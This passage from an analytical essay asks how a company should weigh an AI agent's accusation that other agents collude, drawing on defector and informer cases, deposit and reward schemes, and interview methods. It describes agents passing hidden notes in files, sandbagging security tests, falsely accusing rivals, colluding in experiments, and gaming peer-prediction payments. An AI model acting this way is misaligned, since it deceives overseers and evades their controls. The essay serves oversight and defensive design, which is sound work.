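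Kamel also called another defector, the nuclear scientist Khidir Hamza, a professional liar. When the inspectors showed Kamel a document linked to Hamza, he said it was false, and the nuclear inspector in the room replied that he and his colleagues had reached the same conclusion. Their agreement supported Kamel's claim about the document but did not settle whether Hamza was a liar, since the inspectors had received only the first page, by fax, and the minutes do not establish who wrote the document.

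After Kamel left, the Iraqi government handed over a large cache of documents, said to have come from a farm, and admitted to a much bigger biological programme than foreign agencies had estimated. In *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, a statement prepared for a UN briefing in 1998, the Iraqi presidential adviser Al-Saadi blamed Kamel and other individuals for hiding the papers. Kamel had already dismissed the idea that the documents were on his farm as a joke. Both men had reasons to shift the blame, and Kamel had told the inspectors that Al-Saadi was directly involved in the biological work.

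The documents confirmed an important part of Kamel's account, that Iraq had built these weapons and kept the means to resume production, but not that the weapons were gone. Papers about production do not show what was left, and the government that handed them over had been hiding the papers. One inspector had told Kamel in the interview that his team could find no traces of the destruction.

American analysts concluded from Kamel's revelations about the past that Iraq was very good at concealment. President Bush cited Kamel when he made the case for war in October 2002, and Powell did so in February 2003. Democracy Now! recounts that a Newsweek reporter then obtained the record of Kamel's interview, in which he said that Iraq had destroyed the weapons. People had been using his revelations about the past to argue against that claim.

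After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and that Saddam had ordered Kamel to destroy the biological ones. Kamel's main claim, that the weapons had been destroyed, was true. The WMD Commission remarked that doubts would have remained even if American intelligence had reached one of the few people who knew of such decisions, and Kamel was one of those people. Confirming that the weapons were gone required control of the whole country. The engineer would face the same problem on a smaller scale if her accuser told her that the bloc had no other members or had already disbanded.

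### Accomplices who accuse others

In 1983 Italian police arrested Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, after criminals who had turned informer accused him of belonging to the Camorra, the Naples mafia. Many of the charges depended on one informer, Giovanni Pandico. According to the American broadcaster A&E, it emerged only after Tortora's conviction that Pandico probably had schizophrenia and may have resented Tortora for not showing some handmade goods on his programme. A Naples appeal court acquitted Tortora in September 1986, and Italy's highest court confirmed his innocence in 1987, according to Wikipedia's *Enzo Tortora*. Courts also overturned the convictions of other defendants from the same investigation.

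Italy's 1988 code of criminal procedure requires courts to assess an accomplice's statement together with other evidence that confirms it. This works much like the EU rule on contested confessions, though Italy applies its rule in cases that can carry a life sentence. Such cases still fail on appeal. Cronache della Campania's *Camorra boss Salvatore De Micco's life sentence annulled in the Supreme Court* (2026) describes one in which the judges rejected charges based on informers' statements about a double murder.

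Courts in Northern Ireland relied on a warning instead. From 1981 the police there built large cases on "supergrasses", members of paramilitary groups who testified against their former associates, often many at once. The Detail's *Supergrass system back in the dock after 25 years in limbo* gives an estimated total of 27 supergrasses and 600 suspects by the end of 1985. A judge sat without a jury and could convict on an accomplice's uncorroborated word, provided he first warned himself that doing so was dangerous.

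The meaning of corroboration was unclear. In *Intergovernmental Conference*, a Northern Ireland Office briefing, Chesterton (1985) separates two senses. In the strict legal sense, corroboration must be independent and must connect the accused person with the crime, while in a looser sense it can be anything that suggests the accomplice is truthful. According to the briefing, prosecutors never used an accomplice without at least the looser kind. Much of the supposed support for Curveball was also of the looser kind, since it placed him at a site without showing what anyone did there. In the engineer's case, blank spaces at the ends of lines would show that the accuser knows something about the configuration file, but only a record of the test agent writing them would connect that agent to the notes.

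The best-known supergrass was Christopher Black of the IRA, whose evidence led to charges against 38 people. The trial judge, who was experienced, warned himself about the danger of relying on an accomplice's evidence, but he believed Black and convicted 35 of them. On 17 July 1986, the Court of Appeal decided the appeals of 22 and allowed 18. *The Black Appeal* (1986), a government note written that month, explains that the court set no new standard of corroboration but thought the trial judge had overestimated Black's honesty.

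By then judges were convicting less readily. Official figures in Hansard (1986) show that courts acquitted 13 of 68 defendants in accomplice trials in 1983 and 46 of 72 in 1984. The totals include people who pleaded guilty. More than a dozen supergrasses also retracted their evidence, according to The Irish Times' *Latest failures cast doubt on feasibility of the supergrass system*.

Northern Ireland then moved further from the Italian approach. In 1996 it dropped the compulsory warning, partly because the technical rules had become hard to understand, and left judges to decide how much caution a witness deserved. Gillen (2012), in *The Queen -v- Mark Haddock and Others*, applied the new law in the trial of 14 men, most of them accused by two brothers who had belonged to the same loyalist group. The Detail's *Supergrasses escape 22 year sentences despite lying seven times in court* reports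 that the brothers' sentences fell from 22 years to three in return for their testimony. One brother described a 1996 beating that the police had first raised with him in 2009. He said some of the men were definitely present but could say only that others were "maybe" there. Gillen threw out that charge before the defence had to answer it.

He then acquitted 12 of the remaining 13 defendants of all charges. He found that the brothers had lied to the police and the court, and had sometimes named men who plainly were not there, according to 4NI's *Nine Acquitted Of Tommy English Murder* (2012). The Irish Times' *Loyalists cleared in supergrass trial* reports that the one conviction did not depend on their testimony.

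### Errors that recur

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they do not show how often defectors lie or how often listeners misjudge them. Human defectors also differ from AI agents. Curveball had employers, relatives and a passport, which an AI agent lacks. But the engineer could have complete logs and could put the same question to a hundred copies of the defector, which Nosenko's interrogators could not do. Human motives such as asylum, a grudge or a shorter sentence are easy to recognise, while it is much less clear what a model might gain from a false accusation. The engineer can therefore learn more from the listeners' mistakes than from any impression of what honest or dishonest defectors are like.

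**Counting one source several times.** Curveball's reports seemed to confirm one another as they passed through briefings and estimates, and a known fabricator's report stayed in circulation because nobody had withdrawn it. The same could easily happen inside the payments company. If a monitoring agent summarises the accusation and a third agent repeats the summary in a memory file, the engineer seems to have two more witnesses. She has to trace each agent's claim back to what that agent observed itself. A later section covers the arithmetic for sources that partly depend on one another.

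A detailed account can still be false. A detail is useful if the accuser could hardly have known it without being involved and somebody checks it against a separate record. Curveball was an engineer, so he could have described the equipment without being involved. Language models can produce technical detail on almost any subject, so a model's precise account of hidden messages is even weaker evidence.

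**Believing what already seemed likely.** The analysts expected Iraq to have weapons, judged Curveball reliable because he said it did, and then became more confident that it did. Starting with an expectation and demanding more proof of a surprising claim is reasonable, but the analysts counted their expectation twice, once in the starting odds and again in the likelihood ratio. An engineer who already distrusts the review agent could make the same mistake when judging an accusation against it.

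Both the CIA's believers in the Soviet plot and the Iraq analysts held **a theory of deception that nothing could refute**, because they could explain any finding as the enemy's work. A bloc might well delete its notes. But if finding the notes would make the bloc more probable, failing to find them must make it less probable, at least a little. In the earlier invented example, if the accuser could not edit the file, the chance of finding no blank spaces is 0.40 with a bloc and 0.98 without one. The 0.40 already allows for a clean-up by the bloc. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41, so finding no blank spaces should cut the engineer's odds of a bloc by more than half.

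## Setting terms in advance so that a false accusation does not pay

Curveball probably lied to obtain asylum, but the analysts could only guess at his motives after hearing his story. The payments company can decide before any agent comes forward what an accuser will gain if its report holds up and what it will lose if the report doesn't. These terms change which accusations agents have reason to make, and therefore how credible an accusation is before anyone has checked it, though they don't show whether a particular accusation is true.

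### Why a free accusation may carry no information

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. If the bug-fixing agent wants the review agent gone whether or not there is a bloc, it will make the accusation either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the engineer learns nothing from it. More convincing wording does not help, because the agent would use the same wording if there were no bloc.

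How much cheap talk can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything it knows and the receiver can believe it if their interests coincide. If their interests are directly opposed, neither side does better than if the sender had sent random messages.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender and a receiver whose preferences partly agree. The sender knows a quantity and sends a message about it to the receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the quantity. Under some further assumptions, the message becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer.

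For example, suppose the damage a bloc could do is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The engineer wants her response to match the damage, while the accuser always wants a response one point harsher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. If she believed whatever figure the accuser gave, it would add a point to the true one. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the damage is below or above 3, and she then responds with the midpoint of that range, 1.5 or 6.5. When the damage is exactly 3, the accuser wants a response of 4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to misreport whether the damage is below or above 3. If it wants a response at least 2.5 points too harsh, she can learn nothing from its messages.

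The engineer is in a worse position than in the example because she doesn't know how far the accuser's interests differ from hers. But some claims in a disclosure are more than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end. At the other end, the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses, so the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A claim about a log that the accuser could not edit is close to the verifiable end, while a claim about what the three agents intend is close to cheap talk.

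A stake makes an accusation more informative by penalizing the accuser if someone later exposes it as a lie. As an invented example, suppose that without a stake, agents would accuse in 50% of cases whether or not a bloc exists. If a stake cuts this to 40% when there is a bloc and 4% when there isn't, the accusation alone has a likelihood ratio of 10, because the stake deters most false accusers but only a few honest ones.

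### How a reporting deposit works

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a scheme of this kind for groups of robots and other agents that act in the physical world. It works as follows:

1. Each agent lodges an honesty deposit when it joins the system. It gets the deposit back when it leaves, unless the manager has confiscated it for misconduct.
2. An accuser reports how many agents are colluding and lodges a reporting deposit of the same size. It signs with a ring signature, which proves that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one.
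3. The manager sets aside a reward equal to the honesty deposits of all the agents in the reported group. The accuser then names them and describes what they plan to do.
4. The manager watches the accused. If they go on to behave as the accuser described, they lose their honesty deposits, which pay for the reward, and the accuser gets its reporting deposit back. If they do not, the accuser forfeits the reporting deposit.

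The accuser also loses its own honesty deposit, so that it looks like any other member of the group. The reward returns that deposit and adds one more for each other agent the accuser named. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and only if it comes before the collusion has begun to do damage. A program on a blockchain holds and pays out the money, so the manager cannot withhold it.

Anonymity protects the accuser from the coalition, but a manager who does not know which agent made the report cannot check whether that agent competes with the accused or make sure that it does not inherit their work.

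Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation with ten agents, two to five of which colluded. Both deposits were 1,000 and each completed task earned 100. In one set of runs, a genuine accuser filed a report and two other agents filed false ones. The false reporters ended up with about 6,000 each, compared with 7,000 for honest agents.

That gap equals one deposit. In these runs, the manager received three reports and verified one, whatever the size of the group, so the false reporters lost their stakes. The result shows what a liar loses when the manager catches it, but not how often a manager would catch one. The researchers also measured how often language models colluded after removing the honesty deposit, the reward or the anonymity. They discuss removing only the reporting deposit as a matter of theory, so their experiments do not show whether that deposit makes a model less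 likely to accuse falsely.

### The chance of believing a lie

The argument that lying does not benefit the accuser depends on the chance that the manager accepts a false report. Liu and colleagues assume that this chance is below some small number, because the manager waits to see what the accused do rather than relying on the accuser's evidence alone.

This check is sensible when collusion has a visible and unusual result, such as a robot car parking in front of another robot's work area. It is much weaker against a liar that can choose its own predictions. The bug-fixer could predict that the review agent will approve most of the test agent's changes within a minute, which may happen every day for innocent reasons. The bug-fixer could also cause the behaviour it predicted, for example by writing something in the shared configuration file that the other agents will act on.

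The check can also reject a true report. If the accused learn of the report and drop their plan, nothing happens and the accuser loses its deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that a bloc would have made its members put up collateral, which would go to the accuser if the others backed out. But the accuser can hardly count on a bloc to have such an arrangement or to honour it. Some claims also produce nothing to observe until it is too late. For example, the engineer could confirm in this way that the three agents mean to wreck next month's changeover only by letting them try.

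### When lying pays

The break-even point is easy to work out. Let D be the size of each deposit, k the number of innocent agents that the accuser names, and p the chance that the engineer believes the lie. The accuser gains kD if she believes it and loses D if she does not. Lying pays when

p × kD > (1 − p) × D, which means p > 1/(k + 1).

With four agents accused, lying pays once the chance of being believed exceeds 20%.

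In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the reward grows in proportion to the deposit, so the size of the deposit cancels out of the formula and does not affect the break-even point. This contradicts their argument that a large enough deposit makes false reports unprofitable.

The calculation has so far left out any gain from getting rid of the accused. Liu and colleagues assume that agents do not defame one another without some extra payoff, and the only payoff in their formula is the reward. The bug-fixer might care much more about the work it would pick up. If the removal of its rivals is worth B, lying pays when

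p > D / ((k + 1)D + B).

If removing four rivals is worth 20 deposits, the break-even point falls from 20% to 4%. Larger deposits help here because they make B smaller relative to the deposits. Deposits ten times as large would raise the break-even point to about 14%, but no deposit could raise it above 20%.

Naming more agents makes lying pay at a lower chance of belief:

| Innocent agents named | Break-even with no gain from removal | Break-even if each removal is worth 5 deposits |
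|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 4% |
| 9 | 10% | 2% |

Liu and colleagues consider it a strength that the reward grows with the size of the group, since a member of a large bloc then has more reason to betray it. The same rule also rewards a liar for inventing a large bloc. A longer list may be harder to believe, but it would have to be much harder to believe to cancel this effect, because going from one name to four cuts the break-even point by more than half even if removal is worth nothing.

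One way to stop this is to require a deposit for each name and judge each accused agent separately. The break-even point then stays at 50%, or 14% if each removal is worth five deposits, no matter how many agents the accuser names. But an honest accuser needs a much larger stake to report a large bloc.

A deposit does little to deter a sincerely mistaken accuser, and this scheme can even encourage agents to report weak suspicions. An accuser that has four agents to name and trusts the engineer to find the truth should report them as soon as it thinks the chance that they are colluding is above 20%.

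### Leaving room for honest accusers

A company could deter nearly all false accusations by demanding an enormous stake, but honest agents would also keep quiet. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, analyse this problem for employees who report their firms. In their model, an employee knows whether the firm broke the law and decides whether to report it. A court then reaches a verdict, which may be wrong. The employee receives a reward if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty if it acquits.

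An employee in this position reports when the odds of winning are higher than the ratio of the penalty to the reward. The terms work if that ratio is lower than the odds of winning with a true report and higher than the odds of winning with a false one. If the ratio is too low, even employees of innocent firms report, and if it is too high, nobody does.

Suppose the engineer would accept a true accusation 30% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. The odds of success are then 0.43 for an honest accuser and 0.11 for a liar. With four agents accused and a single reporting deposit, the ratio of penalty to reward is 0.25. This lies between the two odds, so the honest accuser expects to gain and the liar expects to lose. Now suppose the liar also gains 20 deposits from removing its rivals, while the honest accuser gains nothing extra. The company would need a stake of about 2.7 deposits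 to deter the liar, but any stake above about 1.7 would deter the honest accuser too, so no stake would deter only the liar.

Buccirossi and colleagues show that making the penalty equal to the reward is always enough in their basic model. But they assume that the court is wrong less than half the time about guilty firms as well as innocent ones. An engineer who accepts only 30% of true accusations does not meet this condition, so an equal penalty and reward would deter every honest accuser who has nothing else to gain. She might often reject true accusations about a bloc that humans cannot see.

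Changing the standard of proof does not solve the problem, because a stricter standard excludes more true reports along with the false ones. In their model, only greater accuracy helps in every respect, because it reduces both kinds of error. They conclude that rewards are unsuitable where courts are unreliable. The equivalent for the payments company is to improve its logs and tests before offering a reward.

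### Whether rewards have produced false reports

Rewards for human whistleblowers have not made invented claims a major problem in the United States, according to Buccirossi and colleagues, though critics have long predicted a flood of them. People who expose fraud against the federal government there can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of frauds that came to light at large American companies. Employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in industries where such rewards were available and 14% elsewhere.

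This is good evidence that rewards bring out true reports. But the sample includes only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many false reports also came in, and some of the reassurance about false reports comes from the agencies that run the reward schemes.

*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment on protecting whistle-blowers from dismissal. This protection can itself be a reward for an employee who expects to lose the job. When it was easy to get, participants made more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones, and the fraudulent reports gave participants playing prosecutors less incentive to investigate. An agent due for replacement might value protection in the same way, so an amnesty that saves any accuser from being reset could encourage false accusations even without a payment.

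Buccirossi and colleagues object that the theory behind this work leaves out punishment for fraudulent claims, and they expect that including it would change the conclusions. Their objection is reasonable for people, who can be prosecuted for perjury. They also recommend criminal penalties, because nobody can lose more than they own, so fines alone may not deter a human liar when the reward is large. An AI agent has only the property its operator assigns to it, and no court can imprison it. The payments company therefore could not copy the penalties that the American record depends on.

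Rewards might also mislead sincere witnesses. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who thinks outright fabrication is unlikely under the American rules but worries that a large bounty could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious. This is a particular risk with agents built on the same model, because their ordinary similarities already look a little like coordination.

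### Whether models respond to the terms

All these calculations assume that the accuser cares about the reward and the stake. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested an offer of real money on Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. In the prompt, they told the model that Anthropic was training it towards a goal it disliked, either complying with every request or disregarding animal welfare, and gave it a way to object.

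The model objected in 85% of cases when the goal was full compliance and in 75% when the goal concerned animal welfare. When the researchers removed the conflicting goal from the prompt, it objected in 0.5% of cases. An objection was therefore at least 150 times as likely when the model disagreed with its training as when it didn't. Telling the model that its objection would go to Fish, who was responsible for model welfare at Anthropic, raised the rates to 94% and 92%. Adding a promise of at least $2,000 to spend on the model's interests made little difference. The researchers kept the promise and gave $4,000 to charities that reflected the model's requests.

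In this case, a model reported truthfully without a stake, but it was reporting its own disagreement rather than accusing a competitor, and it had no obvious reason to lie. The experiment does not show whether a payment would lead a model with something to gain to make false reports. Greenblatt suggests that $2,000 may have been too little, or that Claude may have no strong preference for resources. If the second explanation is right, taking money away from the model would not deter it from making false reports either.

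The robots in the study by Liu and colleagues did respond to payments. Language models controlled two robot arms and a small car, with instructions that described their roles and objectives. Once the researchers introduced the deposits and rewards, the models avoided collusion, and several offered to report others to collect the reward. The difference may come from the instructions, since each arm's aim was to collect as many blocks as it could. Before relying on any deposit, the company would need to test its own agents in a setting where they could make false accusations.

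An agent also has to believe the offer. Researchers often deceive models in tests, so an agent might think the terms are another test and that losing a deposit would not matter. *Forethought's A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems (2026)* proposes that developers reserve a pair of markers for statements they promise are not deliberately false, with narrow exceptions. Only designated staff could use the markers, and the developer would filter them out of everyone else's messages. The policy also rules out fake offers of cooperation to models that do not know about it. The engineer works for a customer of the developer, so under this policy she could not use the markers herself and would have to ask the developer to confirm the terms.

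### Denying the accuser what its rivals lose

Given the break-even figures, an obvious first step is to make sure that the accuser does not benefit when the accused are gone. The company could announce in advance that an accuser will never take over the work of an agent it names and that making an accusation will not improve the accuser's record. If the company shuts down the review agent, it could give the reviews to a person or a different model. In the example with four rivals, removing the accuser's whole gain would raise the break-even point from 4% back to 20%.

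This works when the accuser wants the rival's tasks, but not when it wants the rival gone. For example, if the review agent has been rejecting the bug-fixer's careless work, the bug-fixer gains from any replacement that is less strict. The company would have to work out what the accuser stood to gain and, in this case, choose a replacement at least as strict.

Misdirection is harder to deter because the accusation may be true. If the bug-fixer exposes three minor partners to protect the agent that manages passwords, the three will behave as the bug-fixer predicted. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, the bug-fixer would recover its deposit and collect three more, so it would profit from the deception.

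A better arrangement would withhold part of the reward and cancel it if the company later finds a member the accuser concealed. The European Commission similarly keeps immunity conditional until the case ends. The company should also keep investigating after it confirms the accusation.

### Paying for evidence rather than for a conviction

If the reward depends on the accused being punished, the accuser benefits from a guilty verdict. The company could instead reward evidence according to how much it strengthens the case, as the Commission does for firms that confess after the first. The likelihood ratio is a natural measure of this. In the earlier example, hidden blank spaces had a ratio of 30 if the accuser could not edit the file and 1.5 if it could. A reward proportional to the logarithm of the ratio would be about eight times as large in the first case.

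The engineer has to set the ratio herself, using what she knows about access to the file. She should not base the reward on detail or the number of documents, because a language model can easily produce more of either. She should reward evidence that clears an agent too, or the accuser will have a reason to withhold it.

Paying for evidence of scheming may encourage more scheming. *Transformer's Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the example of an offer of $5,000 for each piece of verifiable evidence of past scheming. A model might conclude that it should scheme, avoid being caught and keep the evidence to sell. An agent could likewise draw others into passing secret notes in order to report them. Its evidence would be genuine, but the coalition would exist only because of the reward. The company could reduce this risk by refusing to pay any agent that started the coalition,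 although it would then need evidence of who started it.

### Paying later, when checking is easier

Delaying most of the payment is another way to lower the chance of rewarding a lie. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that a developer could pay a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developer's, to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging its work or disclose the signals that models use to collude. The developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for reading a model's motives and could use stored records to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

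Redwood Research also considers models that come forward with nothing to reveal. A model might claim to be a schemer for no particular reason, or because one of its personas behaves that way in some settings. Redwood proposes paying only if the AI really was scheming and was able to help. For an accusation, the equivalent rule would be to pay only if a later investigation confirms that the coalition existed.

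Delaying judgment helps if later investigators are harder to fool. Suppose a false accusation against four agents has a 25% chance of success today but would have only a 5% chance in a few years. An accuser that gains nothing from the agents' removal would then expect to benefit from lying if the company judges the accusation now, but not if the company waits.

But delaying the reward does little to deter a liar if the company removes the accused immediately. Suppose again that the removal is worth 20 deposits to the liar. The liar has a 25% chance of getting that benefit now, which is worth 5 deposits on average. Later it can expect to gain 0.2 deposits in rewards and lose 0.95 in forfeited stakes, so it still gains 4.25 deposits on average. The company has to delay the benefit of removal as well as the reward, or eliminate that benefit.

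Redwood Research notes that delayed payment also fails with an AI that strongly prefers to have its resources now. Such an AI would care just as little about a distant penalty. It may also be unclear who should receive the payment or bear the loss, since the copy that made the accusation may have stopped running long before. Transformer similarly questions whether a deal with one instance of a model binds the others.

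To be able to reopen an accusation later, the company would also need to keep the weights, memory files and activity logs of both the accuser and the accused. If it has deleted the accused agents, it can still punish an accuser that lied, but it can no longer test the agents that were named. Forethought proposes that developers save the weights of every deployed model, along with the prompts and context from situations in which they deceived a model, so that they can compensate models later.

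### Paying accusers that agree

When nobody can check a report directly, a company could pay agents according to how well their reports match. Economists call this *peer prediction*. An agent that has seen signs of a bloc should think it more likely that others have seen them too, and the method relies on this.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the accused are passing secret notes. Two other agents each have an 80% chance of noticing signs of this if the accused are doing it, and a 10% chance of seeing something misleading if they are not. The company asks each agent separately what it has seen.

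Paying the two agents the same amount whenever their reports match does not work. An agent that has seen signs puts the chance that the other has seen them at only 43%, so it does better by saying it saw nothing. The company can fix this by paying 3 units if both report signs and 1 unit if both report none. An agent that has seen signs then expects about 1.3 units for reporting them and 0.6 for denying it. An agent that has seen nothing expects about 0.9 units for saying so and 0.35 for lying. Each agent therefore does best by telling the truth, as long as the other does too.

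The weakness is that two agents can earn even more by telling the same lie. Two honest agents earn an average of about 0.95 units each. If both always report signs of a bloc, they earn 3 each, and the company pays the most for an unfounded accusation. They may not need to communicate, since two copies of one model could work out the same strategy separately.

More elaborate versions ask many questions and reward agents only for agreeing more on the same question than across different ones, so agents that accuse everybody gain nothing. But agents that settle on a list of particular victims can still match on every question and earn the full reward.

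The accused agents can exploit peer prediction too. In the engineer's case, the bug-fixer alleges an agreement and the other three agents deny it. If she rewarded all four for matching answers, the three would benefit from denying it together, whether or not they were guilty. Peer prediction is safe only among agents that cannot coordinate their answers, and she is asking about the agreement because she doesn't know which of her agents can.

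## Taking the statement and drawing testable predictions from it

Once an agent has come forward, someone has to record its account and work out what evidence would show whether it is true. The engineer on duty could spoil the evidence in the first few minutes by telling the accuser what she already knows or by alerting the agents it named.

### Recording the statement before revealing anything

Interviewers can put facts into a statement without noticing. Garrett (2010), in *The Substance of False Confessions*, studied Americans who had confessed to rape or murder before DNA tests cleared them. He obtained trial or pretrial records for 38 of them. According to the police, 36 of the 38 had described specific details of the crime, often details that only the criminal should have known. These people were innocent, so the details had probably come from the police. Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020)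 note that a later analysis of 66 cases gave the same result.

One of the 38, Jeffrey Deskovic, spent more than 15 years in prison. He reportedly told detectives that he had hit the victim with a Gatorade bottle. The detectives testified that they searched the scene the next day and found a bottle cap. The police had turned a tape recorder on and off during one of his interrogations and captured only 35 minutes, so no full recording could show where his knowledge of the crime came from.

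Garrett recommends recording interrogations in full. For an AI agent, a full record includes everything the agent could read as well as the conversation, because an agent with access to the company's files might open the engineer's incident report. She should therefore cut off its access to logs, reports and other agents' files before asking anything. Her first question should contain no facts. She could ask the agent what it knows, how it knows it and how sure it is. Unlike a detective, she can start again after a slip if she first saves a copy of the agent's prompt and memory.

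She can reveal evidence in a later interview, but only a little at a time. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025) warns that interviewers who disclose too much early often get unreliable statements and make it easier for liars to sound convincing. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually, though the size of the effect is uncertain because small studies may have inflated it. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* notes that the interviewer also needs reliable information from another source beforehand. For example, the engineer might ask which files the accuser changed on a certain day while holding back a log that contains the answer. These studies tested people, so models that lie may or may not contradict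 the evidence in the same way.

### Preserving the evidence and keeping the accused unaware

The company should immediately copy the relevant logs to somewhere none of its agents can reach. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that an agent does harm through a sequence of actions, so investigators need the actions in order, along with what the agent had retrieved and which people the system had consulted. They also need to know exactly which agent they are investigating. Before the company replaces the three accused agents next month, it should record each agent's model version, tools and controls, such as the rules on when a person must approve a change.

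The accused agents should not learn of the report, but in the opening example the engineer has already alerted them by asking about the agreement. She may be able to undo this by checking whether her question reached the agents' memory files or any shared document, and restoring earlier copies if it did. But one of them may already have passed on a warning in a form she does not recognise.

If the bug-fixer suddenly stops work after making its accusation, the other agents may notice, but if it carries on, it can warn them or arrange events that fit its story. The company could have it keep working as usual, as the European Commission sometimes does with a firm that confesses to taking part in a cartel, provided that a system outside the agent's control records every file it changes and every message it sends.

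### Splitting the disclosure into claims

A disclosure as a whole is too vague to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes a method for checking statements that companies make about their own agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Before looking at any records, the auditor writes down the exact policy, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the matter, who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor then decides whether the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable, and in the last case names the missing record. For example, if a server has lost one hour of its approval log, the lack of a recorded approval from that hour does not show that nobody approved the email.

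The same method works for an accusation. The table applies it to the bug-fixing agent's story, using the earlier example of notes hidden in blank spaces at the ends of lines.

| Claim | Kind | What the engineer would see if it were true | Who could have forged that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three agents pass notes in the configuration file | Past act | Blank spaces at the ends of lines, in changes the three agents made | Any agent that can edit the file, unless an outside record shows who made each change |
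| They have done so for six weeks | Past act | The same spaces in backups from that time | Anyone able to alter old backups |
| The accuser took part until last Friday | Past act | Notes from the accuser up to Friday and none since | The accuser, by writing notes that nobody answered |
| They get questions wrong on the security test on purpose | Past act | Notes, dated before the test, about which questions to miss | The accuser, if it could write the notes and had seen the questions |
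| They are better at breaking into systems than their scores suggest | Capability | A successful break-in to an isolated test system | Nobody, if the accuser cannot reach the test system to help |
| They mean to make the changeover fail | Intention | A written plan, or changes that would block the new model | The accuser, if it can edit the same files or prompt the others to do so |
| No other agent is involved (implied) | Past act | No other agent reading the notes or acting on them | Forgery is unnecessary, because the accuser can simply leave out a name |

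Zhao points out that one violation contradicts a claim about every action in a period, while supporting such a claim requires records that would have caught any violation. The last claim in the table is of this type, since one further member would refute it and only complete records could support it. The first claim is easier to support than to refute. One authentic note from each agent would be strong evidence for it, but the engineer would need the file's complete history to refute it.

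### Turning testimony into predictions

An accuser that really knows a bloc from inside should be able to do more than describe its past. It could state in advance what the accused will do, or supply a way to read messages that looked innocent. Either would turn testimony into something the engineer can test without trusting the witness. (The manager in the deposit scheme of Liu and colleagues also waits to see what the accused do.)

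Good predictions are specific, have dates and would be unlikely to come true if there were no bloc. For example, the accuser might predict that the test agent will skip a particular security test on Wednesday. If the logs from before the report show that it skipped this test in 5 of its last 100 runs, the chance of being right by luck is about 1 in 20. If three predictions each have that chance, and each is independent of the others, the chance that all three come true by luck is

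1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000.

If a real insider is always right, the likelihood ratio between an insider and a lucky guesser is 8,000. If the insider is right only 80% of the time, all three predictions come true with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, and the ratio falls to about 4,100.

Independence matters much more than this. Suppose all three predictions depend on whether the company is rushing out a release that week. The first might have a 1-in-20 chance of coming true, but once it has, the other two might each have a 1-in-2 chance. The ratio is then at most 80.

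The engineer also has to fix the number of predictions in advance. An accuser that makes 40 predictions, each with a 1-in-20 chance of coming true by luck, will get at least three right about a third of the time. She can make later edits detectable with a hash, a short code computed from a document's text that changes if the text is altered. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that lodging a hash outside the organisation can prove that a record existed and has not changed, while the record stays private. The engineer can therefore lodge a hash of the predictions without putting the predictions where the accused might read them.

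A key to hidden messages needs similar care, because a flexible enough method can find a message in almost anything. The accuser should provide exact rules that a program can apply without the accuser's help. The engineer then runs the program on files the accused wrote and on files that could not contain the messages, such as old ones from another company. If the program finds readable notes only in the first set, the key probably works. A decoded note about something the agents have not yet done is even more useful, because it is also a prediction the engineer can check.

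### Inside knowledge is not guilt

The 8,000 to 1 ratio compares a bloc only with luck, and there are other possible explanations. The bug-fixer works alongside the three agents and may know their habits. It may also have caused the events itself, for example by making the security test fail to load on Wednesday.

Suppose the engineer starts with a 1% chance that the bloc is real, a 1% chance that the accuser is arranging events to frame the others, and a 98% chance that it is guessing. All three predictions then come true. This almost rules out guessing, but the result is equally likely under the other two explanations, so each ends up at about 50%. A fourth and fifth prediction of the same kind would hardly change these odds. But if one more 1-in-20 prediction came true, about something the accuser could not influence, the chance of a real bloc would rise to about 95%.

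The engineer should therefore ask what the accuser could have affected before she considers how surprising its prediction was. Cutting off the accuser's access after it makes the prediction helps, but it may already have left an instruction in a shared file.

A harder case is an accuser that **creates the bloc it reports**, perhaps to collect a reward, because the notes would be genuine and the predictions correct. Experiments suggest that it would find recruits. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of agents, all run on Qwen3-14B. In one set of episodes, they secretly invited some agents to steer the committee towards the wrong decision and told them that the choice to go along was theirs. Of these agents, 560 refused and 1,802 joined, meaning that they agreed in private, voted for the wrong option, or both. Of those who joined, 674 did both.

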